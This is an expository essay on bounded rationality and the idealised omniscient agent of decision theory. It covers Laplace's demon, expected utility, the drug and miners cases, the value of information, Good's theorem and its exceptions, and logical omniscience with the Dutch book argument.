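# Bounded rationality and the ideal of an all-knowing decision maker

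## What decision theory assumes its agent knows

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when the result depends partly on things outside their control. Economists, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists all work with it, and most of them start from an agent that reasons without error and never runs out of time, which is true of no person or machine. Bounded rationality, a term the American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, is rational choice by agents with limited information and limited power to compute. How far the two kinds of agent differ depends on what exactly the ideal agent knows. The usual answer, that it "knows everything relevant", combines several assumptions, and an agent could satisfy some of them but not others.

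### Laplace's demon and economic man

The best-known picture of unlimited knowledge comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and can analyse all of it. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) divides the demon's power into three abilities. Predicting a system means calculating φₜ(x₀), where x₀ is the system's present state and φₜ is the law that carries any state to the state a time t later. The demon observes x₀ exactly, knows the true φₜ, and calculates as fast as it likes.

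Laplace introduced his demon near the start of a book on probability to explain why people need probability. He held that the path of a single molecule of air is as strictly determined as the orbit of a planet, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) calls the demon a straw man. That is a little strong, since Laplace also thought that science keeps drawing the mind towards the demon, though he added that the mind will always stay "infinitely removed" from it. People need probability because they lack the demon's knowledge, and the probability each person should give an event depends on what that person knows. Suppose that three people face the same three urns, A, B and C, and know that one holds only black balls and the other two only white. Someone is about to draw from C. The first person knows nothing more and should give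 a black ball a probability of 1/3. The second also knows that A is white and should give it 1/2. The third knows that A and B are both white and can be certain that the ball will be black.

The essay also contains a rule for choosing: multiply each possible gain by its probability and add up the products. If Paul wins two francs for heads on the first throw of a coin, and five francs if heads comes only on the second, his prospect is worth 2 × ½ + 5 × ¼ = 2.25 francs. Laplace saw that the rule goes wrong when the gains are sums of money. Suppose a game pays two francs for heads on the first throw, four if heads comes only on the second, eight if only on the third, and so on without end. Under the rule, each possible throw adds one franc to the game's value, so the game should be worth an infinite stake, yet no reasonable person would risk even five francs on it. Laplace's remedy, taken from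 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, was to count what a gain is worth to the person who receives it, which economists now call its utility. A franc matters more to someone with a hundred francs than to a millionaire, and on Bernoulli's measure a player with 200 francs should stake no more than nine. Laplace also warned that applying the rule well requires judging the gains, the losses and their probabilities exactly, which he thought took long experience and an unusual freedom from illusion.

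Economic theory assumed that everybody had that exacting judgement. Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes an "economic man" who has stable preferences, enough skill in calculation to always find the best course open to him, and knowledge of his surroundings that is "impressively clear and voluminous" if not quite complete. Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser of ordinary abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, John Stuart Mill's version of 1844 was simply a self-interested person pursuing his own utility, and Frank Knight added perfect foresight in 1921. Some versions of economic man therefore know every fact and others are only very well informed, but all of them calculate perfectly.

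### Decision problems and expected utility

Modern decision theory sets out a choice as a table. In the standard form, which Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces to the statistician Leonard Savage, the rows are the options open to the agent. The columns are states of the world, conditions that the agent does not control, exactly one of which holds. Each cell is the outcome of taking that option in that state. The agent attaches a utility to every outcome, a number for how good it is by the agent's own lights, and a credence to every state, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option A, with outcome Oⱼ in state Sⱼ, is then

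EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ),

and the theory requires the agent to take an option for which this sum is highest.

Thoma gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. Living on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If her credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5, the expected utility of living on it is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go. Going has the higher expected utility only if her credence is above 4/9, or about 0.44.

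The usual defence of weighing outcomes in this way starts from the agent's preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent ranks gambles by expected utility if her preferences meet three conditions. First, she can compare any two gambles, and her preferences never run in a circle. Second, if she ranks P above Q and Q above R, then some gamble that yields either P or R is exactly as good to her as Q. Third, if she prefers P to Q, she still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. She doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as her preferences fit together as if she had, and defenders of the theory have relied on this point ever since.

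Maximising expected utility is one of three classical rules that Simon discussed, and which of them an agent can use depends on how much it knows about the outcomes. An agent that knows which outcome each option will bring picks the best one. An agent that knows the probabilities maximises the expected value. An agent that knows only which outcomes are possible can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which in Thoma's example means staying at home, since a worst outcome of 100 is better than one of 20. Classical theory has therefore always been able to handle ignorance of the facts. Simon objected that every rule still requires the agent to put a definite pay-off, or at least a definite range, on each possible outcome and rank them all consistently, which leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences".

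### Four assumptions in one phrase

A commuter stands at a ticket machine on the first of the month. A monthly pass costs 120 euros and a day ticket costs 7. Her employer hasn't said whether she must come in on 15 days or 20, and she gives each a probability of 0.5. The machine also sells books of ten tickets for 55 euros, in a menu she hasn't opened.

| Ticket | Cost for 15 days | Cost for 20 days | Expected cost |
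|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pass | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Day tickets | 105 | 140 | 122.50 |
| Books of ten, with day tickets for the remainder | 90 | 110 | 100 |

If she cares only about money, she should buy books of ten. Four things could stop her from getting the full benefit of this table. First, she does not know which column she is in. She would know this if she had factual omniscience, which is knowledge of every fact that bears on the choice. Second, she may not have worked out the totals, though they follow from fares she can read on the screen. With logical omniscience, she would be certain of everything that follows from what she knows. Third, the last row may never occur to her. With full awareness, she would have in view every option, state and outcome that could matter. Fourth, her train leaves in one minute, and filling in the table takes three. This would not be an obstacle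 if computation took no time.

She could have any one of these advantages and lack the rest. Suppose she knows all the facts: she will travel on 20 days, and she read the price of the book of ten on a poster this morning. She may still not think of the book when she is at the machine, not know what twenty times seven is, and have no time to work it out. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count not thinking of the book as a limit of awareness, because on their definition an agent is aware of a possibility only if she could bring it into the decision at that moment, without more evidence or reflection.

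If she has only logical omniscience, she is certain of every truth of arithmetic, but she needs time to recall the right one, cannot guess her employer's plans, and never considers that tickets might come in tens. If she has only full awareness, she considers all three tickets and both kinds of month but does not know the totals. If she has only free computation, she can get any sum instantly, but she does not know her employer's decision, is unaware of the third ticket, and is unsure of each total until she thinks to ask for it. More computing power does not always remove that last uncertainty. According to work by Kelly and Schulte cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who is not logically omniscient cannot follow the policy of rejecting any claim that the evidence logically contradicts when the claims are complicated enough, even with unlimited computing resources.

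Awareness is the easiest of the four to miss, because the table does not show what it leaves out. An agent can express doubt about a column by giving it a credence, but only if she has drawn that column. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She can be 90 per cent confident that the moth will eat it, and handle the remaining doubt correctly, without considering that the moth might also eat the native plants. Savage's answer was that a proper table describes everything that might matter to the agent. Thoma notes that the boat example is far from complete by that standard, since it leaves out whether the sailor will have enough money for the year. The philosopher James Joyce accepts that real agents work with smaller tables, and counts them as rational to the extent that they have good reason to believe the full table would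 give the same answer. It is hard to see how the commuter could have good reason to believe this when she has not thought of the ticket.

### Why the ideal Bayesian agent is not Laplace's demon

Standard decision theory makes three of these assumptions but not the first. Its ideal Bayesian agent may be uncertain about any matter of fact, but it knows all logical consequences, has listed every possibility and can compute anything without taking time or effort. Its credences obey the laws of probability, and when it learns E, it changes its credence in H to p(H and E) divided by p(E). In Laplace's urns, the credence that C is the black urn starts at 1/3 and the credence that A is white at 2/3. Someone who then learns that A is white divides 1/3 by 2/3 and gets 1/2, as Laplace said.

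The laws of probability also rule out ignorance of logic. They give probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, so an agent who is unsure of a theorem breaks them, a difficulty that troubled Savage. The demon has no open questions, while the ideal Bayesian agent may have any number about urns, boats and employers, but none about what follows from what it knows. In *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, Gigerenzer and Todd class both figures as "demons" but allow that the Bayesian agent lacks only certainty about the world. The common objection that decision theory assumes an all-knowing agent is therefore wrong about the agent's knowledge of facts, but right about its reasoning and its list of possibilities.

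Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices, who can both calculate without limit. The senior apprentice has the true law of the system but only imprecise observations of its present state, so she spreads her credence over the states it might be in and uses the law to calculate how that spread changes over time. Frigg and colleagues liken her to the ideal reasoner of the statistician I. J. Good, and she is close to an ideal Bayesian agent. She doesn't know the exact present state, but she is exactly as confident at each later time as her information warrants. The junior apprentice has the same observations and a law that is very slightly wrong. In a simulated pond, where the density of fish runs from 0 to 1, his law is never off by more than 0.005 over one week. His forecast roughly matches hers after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks the two forecasts barely overlap, and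 he considers the actual outcome very unlikely. This is one run of one equation, chosen for its sensitivity, though Frigg and colleagues also offer a general argument. The junior apprentice goes wrong because he spreads his credence over starting states but gives none to other laws, and perfect calculation can't make up for that omission.

### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive theories

Whether an unrealistic assumption is a fault depends on what the theory is for. A descriptive theory explains or predicts the choices people make. A normative theory sets the standard for judging a choice, and a prescriptive theory recommends how a particular kind of agent should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms for whole-number arithmetic determine which sums are correct. They do not describe how children add, and reading them to six-year-olds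 would not teach them to add. But a psychologist studying how children add and a teacher both rely on the axioms to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The assumption that calculating takes no time or effort looks false as a description of people. Simon wrote in 1955 that there was no evidence at all that people carry out the classical calculations in choices of any complexity. Defenders reply that people choose *as if* they had calculated. In the commuter's case, one could test this by observing enough commuters to see whether they end up with the cheapest ticket.

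The same assumption can be useful in a normative standard, since books of ten are the best buy at her credences whether or not she has time to discover it. A harder case is a standard that nobody could meet, such as the rule that one's beliefs should be consistent, applied to a person with 140 logically independent beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which borrows the example from Christopher Cherniak, says that this would take about 1.4 × 10⁴² checks and that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to do them. (The entry calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.) Some philosophers conclude that complete consistency cannot be the right standard for people, while others still use it to measure how far people fall short.

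The assumption can do harm when it is used as advice. The commuter would miss her train if she stopped to fill in the table. Thoma observes that expected utility could be both a good standard and a bad guide, if most people are poor at working it out and do better with simpler rules.

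## Knowing all the facts

Standard decision theory doesn't assume that an agent knows all the facts, so we can see what factual omniscience would achieve by adding it. Suppose the woman in Thoma's example learns for certain that the boat is seaworthy. Her credence in that state becomes 1 and her credence in the other becomes 0. The expected utility of each option is then the utility of a single outcome, which is 200 for the boat and 100 for staying at home. An agent that is always in this position, here called the knower, has no use for probabilities, and for it "maximise expected utility" just means "take the best option".

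To rank its options, the knower must know what would have happened if it had taken each of the others, as well as everything that does happen. An agent performs only one of the actions open to it, so only that action has any consequences. Hajek points out in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* that these consequences are trivially both the best and the worst. In the decision table, the knower knows which column is the true one and what every cell in it contains, including the cells for options it will never take.

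### The drug case and the miners case

A much-discussed example from Jackson (1991), *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, counts against trying to do what an all-knowing decision maker would do, as far as we can tell. A doctor has three drugs for a patient. Drug A is certain to give a partial cure. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she has no evidence about which is which. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death 0.

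| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The doctor should give A. The knower would give B or C, depending on the facts, and never A, because it is not the best drug in either column. So the doctor should choose the only drug she can be certain the knower would reject. Choosing whatever the knower would *most probably* give doesn't avoid this problem, since that would mean giving B or C. The exact numbers matter little. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, uses 100, 75 and −100 for the three outcomes, and A is still clearly the better choice.

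The miners case has the same structure. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes it from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. Flood water is rising around ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water half-fills both shafts and one miner drowns. Blocking a shaft saves five miners in expectation and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers should leave both shafts open, although an all-knowing decision maker would block the shaft with the miners in it.

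The rescuers even know that the knower would block a shaft, though not which one. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) discusses an argument that turns this into a puzzle. If, given the facts, they ought to block shaft A, it seems to follow that they ought to block a shaft, and likewise for B. They could then know that, given the facts, they ought to block a shaft, even though doing so would be reckless. The reply is to reject the inference, because "blocking a shaft" also covers blocking the wrong one, and nobody ought to do something that would kill everyone.

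The knower's choice is a poor guide because it depends only on how the outcomes rank, not on how much better one is than another. Kolodny and MacFarlane, who credit this diagnosis to Allan Gibbard, imagine a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, in which case speeding through is best given all the facts, but she should still slow down. If the only danger were a mud puddle, she could reasonably speed up, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. Likewise, in the drug case, if the value of a partial cure fell from 90 to 40, the knower would still give B or C, but the doctor should now gamble, since the gamble's expected value of 50 is more than 40.

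The knower's information would help her. If she hears that the knower would give B, she learns that B is the cure and can give it too.

### Facts or evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor ought to give A. Kolodny and MacFarlane define two simple positions. Objectivists hold that an agent ought to take the best option in light of all the facts, known and unknown, while subjectivists hold that she ought to take the best option in light of what she knows at the time. Kiesewetter's *What kind of perspectivism?* (2018) places G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson among those who think that an agent's obligations depend on the facts, and H. A. Prichard, W. D. Ross, Jackson and T. M. Scanlon among those who think that they depend on her evidence.

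In an example of Thomson's, Billy comes home at nine and flips his hallway light switch, as he does every evening. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this releases a flash of electricity next door, which badly burns Alice. Thomson holds that Billy had an obligation not to flip the switch, and Scanlon holds that flipping it was permissible. Hardly anyone would blame Billy or call him irrational. Thomson's side therefore has to accept that a person can break a moral obligation without being irrational or blameworthy.

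That is easier to accept about Billy than about the doctor. Billy had no idea that he was doing anything wrong, while the doctor, if objectivism is true, *knows* that giving A is wrong and gives it anyway. Moore replied to the charge that nobody can use an objective "ought" by saying that people may be justified in saying that they ought to do something if it is probably best in light of all the facts. This cannot help the doctor, because she is certain that A is not the best drug. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) sets out the argument against objectivism that Michael Zimmerman based on this point. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, and that a conscientious doctor would give A. So giving A is not wrong, and the doctor ought to do whatever has the highest expected value on her evidence.

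Smith thinks the argument proves too much. Suppose the doctor considers it 99.998 per cent likely that objectivism is true. She should still give A, and Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may run a risk of doing wrong. It is hard to see why she may give A when she is nearly certain that it is wrong, but not when she is certain. Smith also turns the argument against Zimmerman's own view. Harry, another doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. He knows that the worst result is −30 without treatment, and −110 or −160 with it, but he cannot estimate any probabilities. A reliable senior colleague has told him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith believes that a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the risk that the patient loses the use of a hand, and would then knowingly do wrong by the evidence-relative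 standard. Harry's case is less clear than the original one, because he has good evidence that one of the treatments has a higher expected value, and it is not obvious that the worst outcome should outweigh this. But Smith is right that an agent may lack the information to apply the evidence-relative standard too.

Utilitarians often turn to expected utility because nobody can tell which act will in fact have the best results. Feldman replies that expected utility is even harder to work out, since it requires the value and probability of every possible outcome of every option. The doctor in the textbook example has four options (three drugs or none), but a real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, or combinations of them. This is a serious objection to using expected utility as a decision procedure, but it is no reason to judge acts by the facts rather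 than the evidence, because the doctor would have even less chance of finding out what is actually best.

Objectivism does better with advice. The rescuers conclude that they ought to leave both shafts open. Someone who knows where the miners are then arrives and tells them, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He seems to be correct and to be disagreeing with them. If "ought" meant "best in light of what you know", his statement would be false, and he would know it. A subjectivist can answer that the rescuers gain new evidence by hearing him, which makes his statement true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this doesn't explain the "No". The answer also fails if the rescuers have reason to distrust him, since they then learn nothing about where the miners are. Kiesewetter thinks that obligation depends on evidence, but he argues that Zimmerman gives an implausible account of such advice by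 tying obligation to the evidence the agent has at present.

Many moral philosophers accept two senses of "ought", one that depends on the facts and one that depends on the evidence. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) calls an act objectively right when it is what the agent ought to do if she knew all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right when it is what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe. In his example of the trapped miners, leaving both shafts open is subjectively right but "certain to be objectively wrong". He says that objective rightness is a moral theory's ideal but has little practical importance.

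Kolodny and MacFarlane reject this solution because the rescuers and the adviser would be using "ought" in different senses and so would not be disagreeing. They also doubt that two senses are enough. Suppose the adviser does not know where the miners are but knows more about the water. He can see that if the rescuers block shaft A, exactly one miner will drown, and that each of the other two choices will save all ten or kill all ten. He tells the rescuers to block A. That is not the best choice given all the facts or given what the rescuers know, so his "ought" would need a third sense, and other advisers would need more. Kolodny and MacFarlane want a single "ought", and to keep it they make a major change to logic. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other,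 so it appears to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. This contradicts the conclusion that they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane keep all the premises and deny that modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "if P then Q" and P to Q, is valid in general, though they argue that most everyday uses of it survive.

The doctor can choose without settling any of this. Her evidence is her only guide to the best drug, and given that evidence she should give A. The facts still matter to her because they are why she wants better evidence.

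### What information is worth

Suppose that the doctor can find out, before she prescribes, which drug is the cure. Whichever it is, she will give it and get 100. Without finding out, she gives A and gets 90. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 to her, and no test can be worth more, because no result could leave her with an option worth more than 100. In general, an agent with perfect information expects

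p(S₁)·(best utility in S₁) + p(S₂)·(best utility in S₂) + …,

and this sum is an upper bound on what any amount of evidence can achieve. In the miners case, perfect information is worth one life. To the commuter at the ticket machine, if she has thought of the books of ten, her employer's decision is worth nothing, since the books are the cheapest choice in both columns.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose that one test identifies the cure 95 per cent of the time, whichever drug it is. If it points to B, the doctor's credence that B is the cure rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Giving B is then worth 95, more than the 90 for A, and the same holds for C. The test is therefore worth 5. A cheaper test is right 80 per cent of the time. Giving the drug it points to is worth only 80, so she gives A whatever the result. The test is worth nothing because it changes her credences without changing her choice.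 A single test has value in this case only if it is right more than 90 per cent of the time.

Adding up the separate values of two tests does not give their combined value. Suppose that the doctor can run the 80 per cent test twice, with independent errors. The results agree 68 per cent of the time, and the drug they point to is then the cure with a probability of about 0.94. When the results disagree, the probability is back at 0.5 and she gives A. Her expected utility is 0.68 × 94.1 + 0.32 × 90, or about 92.8, so the two tests together add 2.8, although either one alone would add nothing.

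None of these values is negative. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, the value of free evidence is never negative. Ramsey had reached a version of this result in the 1920s in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note unpublished in his lifetime. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

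The proof is short, and the following version is close to that of Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let the options be A₁, A₂ and so on, the states S₁, S₂ and so on, and the possible results of a free test e₁, e₂ and so on. An agent who acts now gets

maxⱼ Σᵢ p(Sᵢ)·u(Aⱼ, Sᵢ),

the expected utility of her best option. If she tests first and sees eₖ, she replaces each p(Sᵢ) by p(Sᵢ given eₖ) and takes the option that is then best. Before the test she doesn't know which result she will see, so she weights each one by its probability:

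Σₖ p(eₖ) · maxⱼ Σᵢ p(Sᵢ given eₖ)·u(Aⱼ, Sᵢ).

Since p(eₖ) times p(Sᵢ given eₖ) is p(Sᵢ and eₖ), one can write g(k, j) for Σᵢ p(Sᵢ and eₖ)·u(Aⱼ, Sᵢ), which is the part of option Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is eₖ. The two values become

acting now: maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

testing first: Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).

An agent who tests before acting can choose the best option for each result, whereas one who acts now must take the same option whatever the result would have been. Testing first cannot lower her expected payoff, because she can always ignore the result and take the option she would have taken anyway. It raises her expected payoff unless one option is at least as good as any other after every result she might see.

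| Drug | Test points to B | Test points to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| B | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| C | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50 |

Acting now is worth the largest row sum, 90. Testing first is worth the sum of the largest entries in each column, 47.5 + 47.5 = 95. With the 80 per cent test, each 47.5 becomes 40 and each 2.5 becomes 10. A then has the largest entry in both columns, so testing first is also worth 90.

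Ramsey drew the result as a curve. In the doctor's case, it shows the expected utility of her best option against her credence that B is the cure. The curve starts at 100 for a credence of 0, falls to 90 at 0.1, stays flat as far as 0.9 and climbs back to 100 at 1. A test changes her credence, but the average of the credences she might end up with has to equal the credence she has now. Because the curve never bends downwards, the average expected utility at those possible credences is never below the expected utility at her current one. The 80 per cent test moves her to 0.2 or 0.8, both on the flat part, so her expected utility stays at 90.

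The theorem is about expectations, so a particular result can still do harm. With the 95 per cent test, one patient in twenty dies who would have been partially cured without the test. The expectations are also the agent's own, so if she is wrong about the test's reliability, the theorem guarantees only that testing looks worthwhile to her.

### When free evidence can hurt

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the claim that an informed choice is always at least as good as an uninformed one "clearly false". The claim holds only under the conditions that the proof of Good's theorem assumes, most of which are easy to overlook.

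The evidence has to be free, and collecting it must not change the states or the options. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, so it can't be lit when it is needed. Knowing more can also hurt when other people know what the agent has found out and act differently because of it. According to Wheeler, the usual Bayesian reply to supposed exceptions is that they all involve a hidden cost of learning. That reply fits the match example well enough, but other exceptions come from the agent's own later thinking.

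The agent must expect to respond properly to what she learns. The proof assumes that she will update her credences by the standard rule and then take the best option, and that she is certain of this beforehand. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. He also imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. Neither has reason to want evidence. (For agents who have to estimate from limited data, ignoring some of it can improve their predictions.) But a weaker condition on updating is enough. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that shifts credences without making anything certain, such as a glimpse in bad light. Skyrms generalised it further, to any change of mind that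 the agent trusts in advance. She trusts it if her present credence in a claim, given that her later credence in it will be r, is also r. Ulysses did not trust the change of mind that the Sirens would cause. He expected their song to convince him that the rocks were safe, but this did not make him think them any safer, so he was right to arrange not to hear it.

An agent who can always learn more for free and always postpone her decision risks never acting, because each postponement looks worthwhile. Skyrms points out that the theorem compares acting now with acting later, so it does not apply to a policy of postponing forever.

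The proof also relies on Savage's form of decision theory, in which an agent's credences about the state do not depend on which option she takes. Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by their probability *given* that she takes the option, so an act can count as good because it is good news. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly accurate predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Suppose that she may look inside first, and that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. She knows that once she has looked she will take both boxes, whatever she sees, and that this would be evidence that the opaque box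 is empty. So she refuses to look, even though looking is free and would tell her what the box holds. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which counts only what an act would bring about. Many philosophers would see the refusal as a mark against the evidential theory.

Finally, the agent must have precise credences. Someone with very little evidence may have a credence that is better represented by a range, such as "between 0.2 and 0.7", than by any single number. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to such agents under the plausible decision theories for them. For example, suppose that in the drug case the partial cure, A, is worth only 40. The doctor's credence that B is the cure is exactly 0.5, so she prefers the gamble, at 50. Someone offers her a free test of completely unknown reliability: it might be right anywhere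 from 0 to 100 per cent of the time. Whether it points to B or C, her credence that B is the cure spreads out from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose too that she follows a cautious rule and judges each option by the lowest expected utility in its range. Both gambles now count as 0, so she gives A. She can foresee this before the test, so she expects, given her present credences, that testing will leave her with 40 instead of 50, and she should turn it down. The test would do her no harm if she could decide now to give B regardless of the result and then keep to her decision. *Can free evidence be bad?* therefore names the treatment of such sequences of choices as a likely point of dispute.

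## Knowing everything that follows from what one knows

An agent in standard decision theory can be unsure of the facts, as the doctor and the rescuers are, but the laws of probability require her to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version of the laws that applies to sentences:

1. p(A) is never less than 0.
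2. If A is a logical truth, p(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

Under the second law, the agent has to be certain of every logical truth, however long or obscure. The rest of logical omniscience takes a few more steps. "A or not A" is a logical truth whose parts exclude each other, so p(A) + p(not A) = 1, and no probability can be more than 1. Now suppose that A entails B. Then A and "not B" cannot both be true, so

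p(A or not B) = p(A) + p(not B) = p(A) + 1 − p(B).

Since this sum cannot exceed 1, p(A) cannot exceed p(B). A claim is therefore never more probable than anything it entails, and an agent who is certain of A must be certain of all its consequences. An agent who is certain of each of several claims must also be certain of their conjunction, and so of everything that follows from them together.

An ideal decision maker who is certain of the rules of arithmetic and the definition of pi must also be certain of every digit of pi. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Most people would give this claim a credence of about 1/10, but the ideal decision maker must give it either 0 or 1.

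It is not obvious which truths should count as logical for the purposes of the second law. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, points out that logic in the narrow sense leaves out arithmetic, and it would be odd if a rational agent had to be certain of logic but not of arithmetic. But the requirement should not cover everything that could not have been otherwise. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything but H₂O, yet someone can be ignorant of this without being irrational. Smithies favours extending the requirement to whatever ideal reasoning could establish conclusively without evidence from experience, which includes the digits of pi.

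### A bet on a remote digit of pi

Savage drew attention to the problem in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

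*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a one-off version of the bet. One option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. A logically omniscient agent knows the digit, so the first option has an expected utility of exactly 0 or 1 for her, and she takes it only if the digit is 1. For anyone else, the theory implies only that they should compute the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no method that guesses the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. At a billion billion steps a second, 10¹⁰⁰ steps would take 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

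Most people would take the 0.6. The binary digits of pi look like fair coin tosses, so it is natural to give a 1 a credence of 0.5 and value the first option at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also think taking the 0.6 is rational, provided nobody with limited computing power can predict the digit better than chance. But standard theory can't justify the choice this way, because it doesn't allow a credence of 0.5.

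If it did, it could also assign a value to the computation. Someone who learned the digit before choosing would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is 0.2 more than she gets by taking the 0.6 without computing it. She should compute the digit if the effort reduces her payoff by less than 0.2, and otherwise take the 0.6. This is the kind of allowance Savage wanted.

### The Dutch book argument

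One could avoid the problem by giving up the laws of probability, but there are arguments for keeping them. The best known is the Dutch book argument, which comes from Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The argument has three premises.

1. An agent whose credence in a claim is p should regard p as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. She should be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.
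2. An agent is irrational if her credences commit her to a set of bets that together lose money in every possible world.
3. If her credences break the laws of probability, they commit her to such a set.

It follows that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. De Finetti proved the third premise and also its converse, that no Dutch book is possible against an agent whose credences obey these laws.

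Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 that it won't. She sells two bets for 0.4 each, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. She takes in 0.8 and must pay out 1 whatever the weather, so she is sure to lose 0.2.

Suppose that the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 1, and that an agent with a credence of 0.5 in this sells a bet for 0.5 that pays 1 if the digit is 1. She loses 0.5 in *every* logically possible world, since the digit is 1 in all of them. If the digit is 0 instead, a bookmaker can sell her the same bet for 0.5, and it will never pay her anything. Her credences in the two values add up to 1, as they should, but by the standard of the argument she is as irrational as the person with the odd views about rain.

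Critics question the first premise because people have good reasons to refuse bets at prices they think fair, such as being unable to afford the loss. But logical omniscience depends on the second premise, in particular on what "every possible world" means.

### Hacking's objection

A bookmaker can exploit the person with the odd views about rain without knowing anything about the weather, but to exploit the agent who is unsure about pi, he has to know the digit. Otherwise he can't tell whether to buy or sell the bet. A bookmaker who knew tomorrow's weather could take money in the same way from anybody with a credence of 0.5 in rain, and nobody would conclude that they are irrational.

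In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking traced the trouble to the Dutch book argument, which establishes the laws of probability only if the worlds that count are the logically possible ones. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues that other worlds should count too. If only the actual world counted, an agent would be irrational whenever another option would have turned out better, which confuses the rational choice with the best one. Counting every world that really could have been the case is still too restrictive. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no possible world in which they are two men. Someone who has never heard this might bet as if they were two men and be sure to lose, but she would be uninformed rather than irrational. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat a person who has not yet worked out a theorem any differently.

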